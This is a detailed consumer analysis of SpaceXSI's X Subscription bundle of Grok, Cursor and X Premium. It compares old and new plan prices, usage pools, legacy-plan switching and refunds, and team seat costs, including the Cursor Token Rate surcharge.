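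Few user measurements are available, and they cover the old plans. *Cursor Pro and SuperGrok usage comparison*, a short blog post, repeats figures from a post on X that put monthly use of Grok 4.5 at about 716 million tokens on Cursor Pro and 988 million on SuperGrok. By those figures, Cursor Pro provided about 9 percent more tokens per dollar.

Those totals don't separate new input, cached input and output, which makes them hard to interpret. At the rates Cursor now lists for Grok 4.5, 716 million tokens would be worth $358 if they were all cached input and $1,432 if they were all new input. The totals also come second-hand from one user, and they can't show what a Premium or Super pool contains today.

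Even a careful measurement of usage may soon be out of date. In late October, Grok Bot users began to complain that their usage was running out much faster, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). One user's usage rose from 56 to 100 percent in an hour. Another estimated that Grok Bot had become about three times as expensive to use, and several were angry that nobody had warned them.

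These are individual complaints, but Musk did not deny that something had changed. On 1 November he told a subscriber who had run out of usage four days early that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". When someone else complained, he asked whether a higher tier would be too expensive. TechSpot could not establish whether the change affected every tier or only the cheapest tier that includes Grok Bot.

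It is also unclear whether SpaceXSI made the pools smaller or made Grok Bot use them faster. Smaller pools would have reduced usage for every subscriber, including those who only chat or write code, while faster use would have affected only Grok Bot users. The company could do either without changing the published prices or multiples, because it has never committed to a size for the Plus allowance. Someone who pays for a year in advance has no published amount to cite if the pool shrinks.

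## Does the Premium tier replace $90 of subscriptions?

SpaceXSI advertises the $30 Premium tier as providing "the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro, and X Premium+, previously $90/month combined". The sum is correct, since SuperGrok cost $30 a month, Cursor Pro $20 and X Premium+ $40. But X Premium+ probably included SuperGrok already, so few people had a reason to buy all three, and someone who wanted everything in them could get it for about $60. Premium also leaves out the third-party model usage that came with Cursor Pro, so a programmer who paid only for Cursor Pro will pay more.

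### The overlap between X Premium+ and SuperGrok

In April 2026, X advertised Premium+ as including SuperGrok, according to shareallai's *AI Subscription Comparisons* (2026), a guide based partly on X's sign-up page for logged-in users. The $8 X Premium plan offered only "Enhanced Grok access". According to another guide, by aihubinfo, X used the name "SuperGrok" only in some regions, so not every buyer will have seen it.

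The company's own documentation is vaguer. In its July FAQ, xAI told people to connect their X account to Grok so that it could check their X subscription and "grant relevant benefits", but didn't say whether those benefits amounted to SuperGrok. Cursor, however, gives X Premium+ and SuperGrok subscribers the same level of Grok Bot usage, which fits shareallai's account.

If Premium+ included SuperGrok, Premium+ and Cursor Pro together provided everything in SpaceXSI's sum for $60. SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and the $8 X Premium plan together cost $58. X Premium included the checkmark but had more ads than Premium+. First AI Movers' *Grok AI Models 2025* reported that many people combined SuperGrok with an X plan.

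Some subscribers may have paid the full $90 by mistake. The Grok benefits of Premium+ applied only to the Grok account linked to the subscriber's X account, and xAI described signing in with the wrong account as a common mix-up. Someone who never linked the two could have bought SuperGrok without realising that they already had it. Premium saves this person $60 a month, but they could have saved $30 of that by linking the accounts and cancelling SuperGrok.

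### The third-party usage that Premium leaves out

Cursor Pro included about $20 a month of usage on models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Premium includes none, so subscribers pay for these models from the first request. Someone who used the whole Cursor Pro allowance would have to add $20 of credit to the $30 subscription, for a total of $50. SpaceXSI's statement that Premium has "the benefits of" Cursor Pro is wrong on this point.

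The loss could be more than $20, because Amplifying's profile of Cursor lists $20 of usage on Pro "plus bonus" without giving the size of the bonus. Of the higher Cursor plans, Pro+ included $70 of third-party usage and Ultra included $400.

The change also gives programmers a reason to use the company's own models. A 40-request bug fix on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.30, so Cursor Pro's allowance would cover 15 agent tasks of that size a month. Premium subscribers pay extra for each one on Claude, but they pay nothing extra on Grok 4.7 until the weekly pool runs out. A programmer who thinks Claude is slightly better might therefore use it on Cursor Pro but choose Grok on Premium.

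SpaceXSI presents separate billing as an advantage, because customers pay only for the third-party usage they want and can cap their spending. This is a fair argument for people who never used Claude or GPT in Cursor, since part of their subscription paid for an allowance they didn't need. But these customers don't pay less now, because Premium costs $10 more than Cursor Pro did.

### The value of Grok Bot

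The $90 sum doesn't count Grok Bot, which Premium includes. Grok Bot has its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and can sign in to a user's other apps to do jobs the user describes in chat. During the early beta, the company offered it only to subscribers of SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor's Teams Premium seat, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. Individuals therefore had to pay at least $200 a month to use it. By 21 August, the $60 Cursor Pro+ plan included it, and new customers can now get it for $30.

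This is a large price cut for new customers. It matters less to people who already have one of the plans counted in the $90 total, since they can now use Grok Bot without switching.

The dollar value Grok Bot adds to Premium is hard to estimate because the bot shares the weekly pool with chat and coding. Someone who runs it every day may have little of the pool left for anything else.

### Monthly bills before and after

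The table compares monthly US web prices before tax. The last column adds the cost of third-party models for someone who used all the allowance in their old Cursor plan. The new bills in both columns apply only if the weekly pool covers the subscriber's use of Grok and Cursor models.

| Old plans | Old bill | New tier | New bill without third-party models | New bill with the old third-party usage |
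|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+ | $90 | Premium | $30 | $50 |
| X Premium+ and Cursor Pro | $60 | Premium | $30 | $50 |
| SuperGrok and Cursor Pro | $50 | Premium | $30 | $50 |
| X Premium and Cursor Pro | $28 | Premium | $30 | $50 |
| X Premium+ | $40 | Premium | $30 | Not applicable |
| SuperGrok | $30 | Premium | $30 | Not applicable |
| Cursor Pro | $20 | Premium | $30 | $50 |
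| Cursor Pro+ | $60 | Premium | $30 | $100 |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | Premium | $30 | $430 |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | Ultra | $200 | $600 |
| SuperGrok Plus | $100 | Super | $100 | Not applicable |
| SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | Ultra | $200 | Not applicable |
| X Premium | $8 | Plus | $8 | Not applicable |
| SuperGrok Lite | $10 | Plus | $8 | Not applicable |
| SuperGrok Lite | $10 | Premium | $30 | Not applicable |
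| X Basic | $3 | Plus | $8 | Not applicable |

Someone who subscribes only to X Premium+ saves $10 a month, or $95 a year with annual billing, and also gets Cursor. X Premium subscribers pay the same $8 for Plus and gain some use of Cursor. SuperGrok subscribers also pay the same and gain Cursor and the X features.

People who want only Cursor pay $10 more for Premium than for Cursor Pro if they use no third-party models. The difference grows by a dollar for each dollar of third-party usage up to $20, then stays at $30 because both kinds of plan charge the same API rates for extra usage. A light user could consider Plus, which costs $12 less than Cursor Pro but excludes third-party models, cloud agents and adjustable settings.

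A Cursor Ultra subscriber who moves to Premium can realistically expect a $30 bill only if they barely used the old plan, because Premium's weekly pool is much smaller. A programmer who works almost entirely with Claude could use Premium for $430, while someone who uses both Claude and the company's own models heavily may need the Ultra tier, for $600. Both would pay far less on Cursor Ultra, at $200. Premium is cheaper than Cursor Ultra only when third-party usage is below $170 a month and Premium's pool covers the rest.

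SuperGrok Heavy subscribers save $100 a month by moving to Ultra, but they should first confirm that it includes the Heavy setting. In the Grok 4 version, Heavy could run up to 16 agents in parallel on one question, according to Token Plan, a site that compares AI subscriptions. Ultra could also include less usage than SuperGrok Heavy. Because it costs a third less, it would still provide more usage per dollar if its allowance were more than two-thirds of SuperGrok Heavy's.

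The X Subscription has no tier at the same price as X Basic or SuperGrok Lite. Plus costs $5 more a month than X Basic, or $48 more a year with annual billing. It adds the checkmark, fewer ads and AI usage, but someone who pays $3 a month just to edit posts may not want any of these. The Free tier doesn't replace X Basic, because its only listed X features are posting, replying and following.

SuperGrok Lite subscribers can save $2 by moving to Plus, but they would probably lose video generation, which seems to start at Premium, a tier that costs three times as much as Lite. At the API rate of 14 cents a second for 720p video, a six-second clip costs 84 cents, so the $22 difference between Plus and Premium would pay for 26 clips. Plus is the better choice for someone who makes fewer clips than that, can use the API and doesn't need Premium's other features.

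### Whether the new tiers include more usage

SpaceXSI says the new tiers give more usage per dollar than the plans they replace. It also says subscribers get "at least twice as much coding usage" on the company's own models as they would on the equivalent Cursor plan. The first claim can also hold only for the company's own models, because the new tiers include no usage of third-party models.

If Premium gives twice Cursor Pro's usage of those models for 1.5 times the price, a subscriber gets a third more usage per dollar. The new Ultra tier costs the same as Cursor Ultra, so twice the usage would mean twice as much per dollar. Super has no exact counterpart, but at $100 it would give 20 percent more usage per dollar than the $60 Cursor Pro+ if it included twice the usage.

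These claims can't be tested directly because the pool sizes are unpublished, but the published ratios show what would have to be true for the claims to hold. Ultra includes 12.5 times as much usage as Premium. In *Question about First-party models pool limits between Pro, Pro Plus, and Ultra*, Cursor said its old Ultra plan had about 20 times the total volume of Pro.

If that ratio also applied to the pool for Cursor models, twice the old Ultra pool would be 40 times the Cursor Pro pool. Premium, at 1/12.5 of that, would have to include at least 3.2 times as much as Cursor Pro. This would be a much better deal than SpaceXSI advertises, with more than twice the usage per dollar.

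But Cursor didn't give a separate ratio for that pool. If Premium includes exactly twice as much as Cursor Pro, the new Ultra tier includes 25 times as much as Cursor Pro. The claim then holds only if Cursor Ultra's pool was at most 12.5 times Cursor Pro's. Premium could therefore include from two to more than three times Cursor Pro's usage, but only the lower figure is promised.

In July, Cursor permanently doubled the included usage of its own models, and SpaceXSI doesn't say whether its comparison uses the pools from before or after that change. If it used the earlier pools, Premium might include no more coding usage than Cursor Pro does now, at a price 50 percent higher. That would contradict the company's promise of more usage per dollar, so it more likely used the doubled pools.

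The old plans also had separate allowances, which matters for anyone who used both Grok and Cursor heavily. One user estimated that, for Grok 4.5, Cursor Pro and SuperGrok together provided about 1.7 billion tokens a month, including 716 million from Cursor Pro. If Premium includes twice as much as Cursor Pro, it provides 1.43 billion, 16 percent less than the two old plans combined. If it includes 3.2 times as much, it provides 2.29 billion, or 34 percent more than the old plans.

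By this rough estimate, SpaceXSI could keep both of its promises about Premium and still include less usage than the plans in the $90 sum. Someone who regularly used up both allowances would be safer trying Premium for a month before paying for a year. Someone who used up only one is less likely to run short, as long as they spread their work over the month.

### A month's work in one week

For Cursor users who do most of their work in a short period, the change from a monthly pool to a weekly one can cancel out the extra coding usage.

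Suppose, for illustration, that Cursor Pro's monthly pool covers $100 of Grok and Composer usage at list prices, and that Premium includes exactly twice as much per month. A month has about 4.35 weeks, so Premium's $200 would be split into weekly pools of about $46.

A freelance programmer who needs $100 of usage in one week and nothing for the rest of the month would pay $20 on Cursor Pro. On Premium, the pool would cover $46 and the programmer would have to buy $54 of credit, bringing the month's bill to $84. Waiting for the next refill would avoid part of that cost but could delay the work.

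The programmer pays less if the pool is full when the work begins and refills in the middle of the busy week. They can then use two pools, together worth $92, and need only $8 of credit, which lowers the bill to $38. Someone who spreads the same $100 of work evenly over the month uses about half of each weekly pool and pays $30.

The problem would be smaller if Premium included 3.2 times Cursor Pro's usage, because the weekly pool would then be worth $74. The user would pay the other $26 in credit, for a total bill of $56. For one week's pool to cover a full month of Cursor Pro usage, Premium would need to include about 4.35 times Cursor Pro's monthly usage.

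### Reactions to the bundle

For developers, the simplest argument in favour of the bundle is convenience. Smith (2026) wrote in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* that SpaceX wants to be "the single line item" for a person's coding tool, chatbot and social media account. Kanchwala (2026) attributed the $90 comparison to the company in *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium*.

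One subscription is easier to manage than three, but it is also harder to leave. Under the old plans, a programmer could replace Cursor with a competing editor and keep SuperGrok and X Premium+. Cancelling Premium saves the full $30 but also ends the paid Grok and X features.

SpaceX also had a commercial reason to steer Cursor's users toward Grok. In April 2026, after SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor, the investor Tunguz wrote that xAI's weekly usage had fallen 90 percent from its peak. Cursor had millions of users but depended on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell competing products. Tunguz argued that this dependence put pressure on Cursor's profit margins.

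The X Subscription could help with both problems. It includes Grok usage for everyone who pays for Cursor and charges separately for competitors' models. The old arrangement may have been expensive for Cursor because a Cursor Ultra subscriber could pay $200 and use $400 of third-party models. Cursor would lose money on that customer unless it got those models at a large discount.

The choice of third-party models may shrink as well. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, citing past contract violations by Musk's companies. Cursor still listed OpenAI as a supplier in late November. Readers may want to check that GPT models are available before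 buying credit for them.

The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that OpenAI's withdrawal would help Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and make Cursor more dependent on SpaceX's relationships with other suppliers. It also thought Anthropic had a reason to keep working with SpaceX, whose computing power Anthropic wanted to use. If so, Claude is more likely than GPT to remain in Cursor, but IDC was inferring Anthropic's motives.

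Cursor's earlier plan changes had already made some customers wary. In the forum thread *Legacy Individual Plan*, which predates the bundle, a subscriber of almost three years complained that Cursor had "repeatedly failed to maintain user trust". Cursor had changed its plans several times and had begun requiring people on an older individual plan to use Max Mode, which costs more. After the launch, Grok Bot users complained similarly when their usage began to run out faster without warning.

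In the forum thread *Will 2x first party be removed?*, a customer asked whether Cursor's doubled usage would last for a full year's subscription. Cursor replied that it had no plans to reduce the usage but couldn't guarantee the same plans for the whole term. If the usage did fall, it would consider refunds case by case. That answer concerned the old plans, but SpaceXSI hasn't guaranteed a fixed amount of usage on the new ones either.

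## Switching from an older plan, or keeping it

When SpaceXSI launched The X Subscription, it told existing SuperGrok, Cursor and X Premium subscribers that they could keep their plan, price and features. They can also switch to a new tier and get a refund for the unused part of the period they have paid for, but they can't switch back. Cursor calls the change permanent and does not offer its legacy plans to new customers.

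Subscribers who are unsure lose little by waiting, because the refund covers the time left on the old plan whenever they switch. They might miss a discount, since SpaceXSI shows limited-time offers for switching in subscribers' billing settings. Its launch announcement didn't include the size of these offers or an end date.

### Which tier matches which old plan

Cursor's help page pairs each of its legacy plans with a new tier.

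| Legacy Cursor plan | Monthly price | Comparable tier | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby | Free | Free | Free |
| Start (India only) | ₹649, including tax | Plus | $8 |
| Pro | $20 | Premium | $30 |
| Pro+ | $60 | Super | $100 |
| Ultra | $200 | Ultra | $200 |

"Comparable" does not mean equally priced. Super, for example, costs two-thirds more than Pro+.

For a Pro+ subscriber, SpaceXSI's promise to at least double coding usage therefore applies to the Super tier. Premium costs half as much as Pro+ but includes only 4/15 of Super's usage. If Super includes exactly twice the coding usage of Pro+, Premium includes about 53 percent of Pro+'s coding usage.

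The page does not pair the Grok and X plans with tiers.

### The steps, in order

1. **Check whether the option is available.** SpaceXSI is introducing switching gradually. The option appears in a subscriber's billing settings once the account is eligible.
2. **Combine the accounts.** SpaceXSI's announcement links to a page on Cursor's website for this. To connect an X account, subscribers open the account settings on the Grok website and choose "Connect your X Account".
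3. **Choose a tier and a billing period.** Monthly billing is the safer start.
4. **Pay for any outstanding usage.** Cursor puts pay-as-you-go usage that it hasn't yet billed on one final invoice. The switch does not go through until the subscriber pays it.
5. **Receive the refund.** The checkout cancels the Cursor, SuperGrok and X Premium subscriptions that the subscriber has combined, and the refund for unused time is automatic, according to Cursor's *Refunds*.

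Canceling the old plan first and then buying a new one is a mistake, because an ordinary cancellation only stops future charges. Outside the switching process, Cursor considers refunds for individual plans only if the charge is less than about two weeks old and the customer hasn't used the plan in that billing period. X has treated its subscriptions as non-refundable unless the law requires otherwise. Someone who cancels an annual plan after a few months could therefore lose money they would have gotten back by switching.

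An offer in summer 2026 gave SuperGrok Heavy subscribers free Cursor Ultra for as long as they kept Heavy, according to a reply in the forum thread *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok*. Switching cancels Heavy, so it would presumably also end the free Cursor plan and its allowance for third-party models.

After switching, subscribers manage the plan from the Grok dashboard. Upgrades between the new tiers apply immediately, and downgrades apply at the end of the billing period. Linking a Grok account to a Cursor account no longer affects Grok Bot usage.

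### An annual Cursor Pro refund

Suppose someone switches five months into a year of Cursor Pro that they paid for upfront. They would have paid $192, or $16 a month, based on the 20 percent discount Token Plan lists for annual billing on Cursor's legacy plans. A customer in the forum thread *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid* gives a price of $1,920 for annual Ultra, which is consistent with the same discount.

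Seven months remain, so the refund should be about $112 before tax. Counting days instead of months would change it only slightly.

If the subscriber then buys a year of Premium for $300, the net cost that day is $188. With monthly billing, the refund pays for a little under four months of Premium. Premium costs $210 over the seven months that were left on Pro, which is $98 more than keeping Pro, after the refund. Any unbilled usage is charged in addition, and Cursor doesn't refund usage already consumed.

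Cursor uses a different rule for upgrades between legacy plans, basing the credit on the unused allowance and ignoring the time left. A monthly Pro subscriber who has used three-quarters of the allowance after one week would get a $5 credit for upgrading to Pro+, but a refund of about $15 for switching to The X Subscription.

### Purchases through Apple and Google

The one stated exception to the automatic refund is a Cursor subscription billed by Apple through the App Store. The subscriber has to cancel it and request any refund from Apple. Switching does cancel and refund Grok Bot subscriptions bought in the iPhone or Android app.

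It is less clear whether people who bought SuperGrok through Apple will get the automatic refund. Cursor says the refund covers SuperGrok and mentions no separate rule for App Store purchases, but xAI says Apple handles all refunds for those purchases. These subscribers may want to check their Apple subscriptions after switching to make sure SuperGrok has stopped.

SpaceXSI itself reviews refund requests for SuperGrok bought on the web or through Google Play. Approved refunds usually arrive within five to ten business days. Google Play customers still have to cancel through Google to end the subscription without switching.

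Customers who use a legal right to withdraw from the new plan get their money back. ConductAtlas, which keeps records of companies' terms, quotes a clause in which the company promises to repay them within 14 days. Cursor describes the switch as permanent, however, so withdrawing may not restore their old plan.

### Common problems

Most of the trouble comes from having several accounts, each with its own login and billing.

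| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two subscriptions are running | Separate charges from Cursor, SpaceXSI, X or an app store | Combine them through the switch, or cancel the one you don't need |
| Apple still bills for Cursor after the switch | An Apple charge as well as the new plan's charge | Cancel through Apple and ask Apple for a refund |
| The subscriber is using the wrong login | The plan is missing on one device, but there is only one charge | Sign in with the account that bought the plan |
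| The subscriber signed up with Apple's Hide My Email | Grok doesn't recognise the subscription | Use "Sign in with Apple", not the relay address |
| The payment hasn't reached the account | The card shows a charge but the plan still shows as free | Wait a few minutes, refresh, then sign out and back in |
| A final Cursor invoice is unpaid | The switch doesn't finish | Pay the invoice |
| The Grok account has a link to another Cursor account | An error message about an existing link | Contact support with both email addresses |
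| The billing button doesn't open | Nothing happens after a click on "Manage Subscription" | Turn off the ad blocker or try a private browser window |

A subscriber can be billed for two plans without any error. Cursor's *Plans and billing* explains that a Cursor plan and a SuperGrok or X Premium+ plan can both stay active, and that buying one does not cancel the other. The bills merge only if the subscriber switches to the X Subscription.

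A payment that seems to have failed is often delayed. According to Cursor's *Payment completed but plan not updated*, the plan usually updates within a few minutes. Buying it again during that time could create a duplicate. If the plan still shows as free after that, support will need the date, the amount and a receipt.

Linking errors are harder to fix. One customer in the *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok* thread accidentally deleted a Cursor account and then couldn't link SuperGrok Heavy to a new one, because the Grok account was still tied to the deleted account. Cursor's support staff can't undo such links, so keeping the old account during the switch is safer.

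A large, unfamiliar invoice may be a renewal. xAI says these invoices are often for a yearly SuperGrok Heavy plan. Cursor asks customers to contact support before disputing a charge with their bank, because a dispute can delay the resolution and affect the account.

### What ends a legacy plan

People on a legacy Cursor plan lose it if they switch to The X Subscription or cancel. They can still move between Pro, Pro+ and Ultra. They can change from monthly to yearly billing at any time, but from yearly to monthly only when the paid year ends.

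The rules for SuperGrok and X Premium are less explicit. According to xAI's FAQ, updated on 3 November 2026, web subscribers can still change their SuperGrok plan in billing settings. Neither the FAQ nor the launch announcement makes clear whether subscribers keep their legacy terms if they change their plan or billing period. It would be sensible to ask support first.

Older advice on Cursor's forum is stricter because it concerns an earlier plan, which included a fixed number of requests. According to a reply in *Discussion*, apparently from Cursor's staff, users permanently lost that plan if they upgraded to Pro+ or Ultra, changed their billing period, or cancelled and resubscribed. A few people may still have this plan, and the newer, looser rules may not protect it.

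### How long Cursor kept its last promise

The history of that request-based plan is the best available evidence of how long "keep your current plan" might last. Until June 2025, Cursor Pro included 500 requests a month, and some models used more than one at a time. Customers who ran out could pay for more or wait longer for each answer, according to Cursor's *Plans & Usage*.

Cursor replaced this system with metered usage on 16 June 2025, according to FinTech Weekly's *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Pricing Shift*. Willison writes in *cursor clarifying our pricing* that many customers were used to their access stopping at a limit and instead ran up large bills. Cursor revised its price page on 30 June and apologised on 4 July. It offered refunds for unexpected usage between 16 June and 4 July. AI News reports that the company defended the change itself, arguing that newer models could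 use many more tokens on a single long request.

Existing subscribers could at first keep their 500 requests. On 23 June, T1000 (2025) reported in *Old Pricing Model* that the Cursor team had said the old plan was unchanged. In *New Pricing and Slow Pool*, someone who appears to be a staff member told subscribers that it would stay the same "until you switch to the new model". This surprised one customer, who had thought the plan would end with the current annual subscription.

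Later answers supported that customer's understanding. In *Cursor Plan after 1st year*, Andrea asked what would happen at renewal, and someone who appeared to be staff replied that the plan would move automatically to the new system on 22 April. In *Question for Old Plan Users*, someone who had offered to ask the team reported that all old plans would renew as new ones. The staff member who replied in *Discussion*, however, would not guarantee what would happen at renewal.

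Fewer reports come from customers. In *Question for Old Plan Users*, one customer warned that switching from monthly to yearly billing had triggered the new pricing, with no way to return to the old pricing. Another, in *Question about future model access for the 500 request-based plan*, reported losing the old plan without having done anything. These are individual customers' reports, and not everyone lost the plan, since Cursor's documentation still lists rates for request-based plans.

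Those who kept the plan found that it covered less. It did not include new frontier models, which subscribers could use only in Max Mode at API list price plus 20 percent, so a Claude task listed at $1.30 costs $1.56. In *Legacy personal plans?*, a customer suggested a small weekly allowance of these models. The respondent thanked the customer but would not explain the policy or promise a change. Someone in *Legacy Individual Plan* quoted an earlier assurance that the Max Mode requirement would not apply to individual plans. Another customer, in *A Plea from a Long-Time, Grandfathered User*, objected to official talk of eventually "sunsetting" the old plans.

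The 2026 promise is broader because it covers price and features as well as the plan. But SpaceXSI has not committed to keeping legacy plans for any set number of years. Cursor's record suggests that subscribers can rely on a legacy plan only until the end of the period they have already paid for. Even within that period, a plan can become less useful if new models cost extra.

Cursor warns that the new tiers' prices may change too, so switching gives a subscriber no firmer guarantee. The risk of losing a legacy plan is therefore a weak reason to give it up early. If Cursor ends the plan at renewal, the subscriber can choose a new tier then and will have missed at most a limited-time offer.

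## Buying for a team or a company

Organisations can buy The X Subscription on a self-service Teams plan, which charges for each person's seat, or negotiate a price for an Enterprise plan. Teams offers Premium seats at $30 a month, Super seats at $100 and Ultra seats at $200, but no Plus seats. Each seat comes with the same weekly pool as the individual tier of that name.

Cursor's *Team Pricing* also describes a Free seat with no team allowance. Someone with this seat uses their personal plan, or the small free allowance if they have none. It suits finance or IT staff who manage the account without writing code. A team can mix seat types as long as at least one member has a paid seat.

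Colleagues can't share their weekly pools. If one programmer runs out on Wednesday while another is on holiday, the absent programmer's pool goes unused and the team pays for the first programmer's extra work from its shared prepaid balance. That balance also pays for every request to a third-party model.

Individual subscribers can use Cursor's Auto setting only in Cost mode, which always draws on the weekly pool. Teams can also use Balance and Intelligence modes, which may send a request to a third-party model and charge it to the prepaid balance. A team can keep Auto within its weekly pools by using only Cost mode.

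### What Teams adds and what only Enterprise has

| | Teams | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Included usage | A separate weekly pool for each seat | One pool across Grok and Cursor |
| Payment | Card | Invoice, purchase order or wire transfer |
| Single sign-on with the company's own login | Yes | Yes |
| Central billing and usage analytics | Yes | Yes |
| Team-wide privacy settings and control over how long chats are kept | Yes | Yes |
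| Accounts that open and close automatically as staff come and go (SCIM) | No | Yes |
| Spending limits | For the team and for each member | Also for groups |
| Audit logs and service accounts | No | Yes |
| Priority support | No | Yes |

Teams also get an internal marketplace where they can share rules and plug-ins for their agents. Privacy mode, which stops Cursor and the model makers from training on a customer's code, is on by default, and administrators can make it compulsory. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Cursor wird Grok Build* that the code still goes to whichever company runs the model.

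### The older team seats

Many companies already have Cursor Teams seats from before October. Cursor's *Improvements to Teams Pricing* introduced the last version of those seats in June 2026. A Standard seat cost $40 a month, or $32 with annual billing. A Teams Premium seat had five times the usage of a Standard seat and cost $120 a month, or $96 with annual billing. Cursor expected the Premium seat's allowance for its Composer model to last 99 percent of users through a month of heavy agent work.

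The amount of third-party usage these seats included is less clear. An earlier version of Cursor's *Team Pricing* listed $20 of monthly usage for each $40 seat, covering all models at API list prices plus a surcharge. In June, Cursor split this usage into one pool for its own models and one for third-party models, and stopped publishing an amount.

On Cursor's forum, fan.zhang asked in *How much third-party API allowance does the Team plan include?* whether the amount was $20 or $40, and Cursor replied that it didn't quote a figure for teams. Another customer, eyablon, objected that "a percentage of an unknown is still an unknown" and that Cursor could shrink the pools without anyone being able to tell. Cursor's employee conceded that the new system didn't have the old one's fixed dollar commitment, and said that the old Premium seat's fivefold usage applied to the total, not to each pool.

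Cursor still promises "at least $20/mo of agent usage per person" on a sales page for the older seats, but doesn't divide that amount between the two pools. The best guess is therefore $20 of third-party usage on a Standard seat and $100 on an old Premium seat, but Cursor hasn't publicly committed to either figure.

The older seats have one advantage for people who never use Claude or GPT. When their pool for Cursor models runs out, Cursor lets them use the third-party pool instead, according to a reply in *Teams' first-party model pool* (2026). The new seats have no second pool.

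### Testing "3x more coding usage"

In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI said the new team plan was "priced lower per seat than older Cursor Teams" and included "3x more coding usage".

The price claim is true for monthly billing. A new Premium seat, the closest match to a Standard seat, costs 25 percent less, and a Super seat, the closest match to an old Premium seat, costs 17 percent less. But a company that pays annually for its old seats would save only $2 by moving someone from Standard to a new Premium seat on monthly billing, and would pay $4 more by moving someone from an old Premium seat to a Super seat.

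Annual billing for the new seats might restore the saving. Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types* lists a 20 percent discount for paying yearly, which is the discount on the old seats. The discount on the new individual tiers is about 17 percent. Cursor lists no annual price for the new team seats, so a buyer should ask for one.

The usage claim is harder to test, because the pool sizes are unpublished and SpaceXSI doesn't say which seats it compared. Suppose a new Premium seat has exactly three times the Cursor-model usage of a Standard seat. A Super seat has 3.75 times as much as new Premium, so it would have 11.25 times as much as Standard. If the old Premium seat had five times Standard's usage, Super would have only 2.25 times as much as the seat it replaces. For Super to reach three times, the new Premium seat would need four times Standard's usage. The claim is therefore more likely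 to hold for ordinary users than for the heaviest ones.

A tripling may also be less impressive than it sounds, because the Standard seat seems to have included little usage to begin with. SpaceXSI promises individuals on the Premium tier at least twice the coding usage of Cursor Pro, and a team's Premium seat has the same pool. If that pool is exactly twice Cursor Pro's and three times the Standard seat's, the $40 Standard seat included two-thirds as much usage as the $20 Cursor Pro plan.

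One customer's figures suggest a wider gap. Shubham_Jain, whose five-person team had moved from Cursor Pro to Teams, wrote in fan.zhang's thread that 17 million tokens had used up 10 percent of the Teams pool, while 340 million had used less than half of the Pro pool. That would make the Teams Standard pool about 170 million tokens and the Pro pool more than 680 million. Cursor fairly objected that token totals depend on the model and on how much of the text is cached, but also said the difference was worth reviewing. Shubham_Jain planned to go back to Pro.

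### Companies that bought Grok as well

xAI had its own plan for organisations, called Grok Business. It cost $30 per seat a month and gave staff a shared workspace and higher limits, according to TestingCatalog's *ICYMI*. A company that paid for both Grok Business and a Standard Cursor seat spent $70 a month on each person. A new Premium seat covers both products for $30.

A team of ten saves $400 a month. If all ten had used $20 of Claude a month on their old Cursor seats and now had to pay for it, the company would still save $200. As with the individual plans, people who used both products heavily may run out of usage sooner. SpaceXSI doesn't mention Grok Business in its announcement when it explains who can switch, so Grok Business customers should ask before cancelling anything.

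### The Cursor Token Rate

Teams and Enterprise customers pay $0.25 per million tokens on top of the API list price for many third-party models. Cursor calls this surcharge the Cursor Token Rate and says it pays for search, for running and routing models, and for other infrastructure.

The surcharge of $0.25 per million tokens is the same for output and cached tokens. It adds little to Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million, but it more than doubles the cached-token price of $0.20 per million.

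The 40-request bug fix from the earlier model comparison uses 2.12 million tokens, so the surcharge adds 53 cents each time a team runs it on an eligible model.

| Model | List price of the task | Surcharge | Price for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, after the weekly pool runs out | $1.32 | None | $1.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.60 | $0.53 | $1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.30 | $0.53 | $1.83 |
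| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.70 | $0.53 | $2.23 |

Claude and Grok cost about the same for this task at list prices, but a team pays 39 percent more with Claude. The difference would be smaller for work that rereads less text.

Cursor models and anything that runs in Auto's Cost mode are exempt. Third-party models are also exempt if their cached input costs less than $0.10 per million tokens in every pricing tier. Gemini 4 Argon's costs exactly $0.10, so it does not qualify. The exempt models are mostly small and cheap, and Cursor lists Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini among them.

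Using the company's own API key doesn't avoid the surcharge. A team that pays Anthropic directly for Claude still owes Cursor the 53 cents.

The surcharge also applies to the old seats, where it counts against the included third-party usage, so it isn't a reason to stay on them. It used to cover more requests. A copy of the June documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes applies it to all requests outside Auto, with no exception for the company's own models.

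### A ten-person example

Suppose a company has eight people on Standard seats and two on old Premium seats, all billed monthly. It pays $560 a month. Eight new Premium seats and two Super seats would cost $440, saving $120 a month.

Third-party usage reduces that saving. Both plans charge the same rates and the same surcharge, so the only difference is the usage that the old seats included. The table uses the best guess for that usage, which is $20 per Standard seat and $100 per old Premium seat, or $360 in all. Its figures also rest on the assumptions that people use third-party models in proportion to their allowances and that the weekly pools cover all use of Cursor models.

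| Third-party usage a month, including surcharge | Old seats | New seats | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $560 | $440 | Saves $120 |
| $60 | $560 | $500 | Saves $60 |
| $120 | $560 | $560 | None |
| $360 | $560 | $800 | Costs $240 more |
| $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,440 | Costs $240 more |

The saving disappears at $120 of usage a month. On Claude Opus 5.5, that is about $85 at list prices plus $35 in surcharges, enough for 65 bug fixes, or six or seven per person. A team that relies on Claude could easily do that many in its first week.

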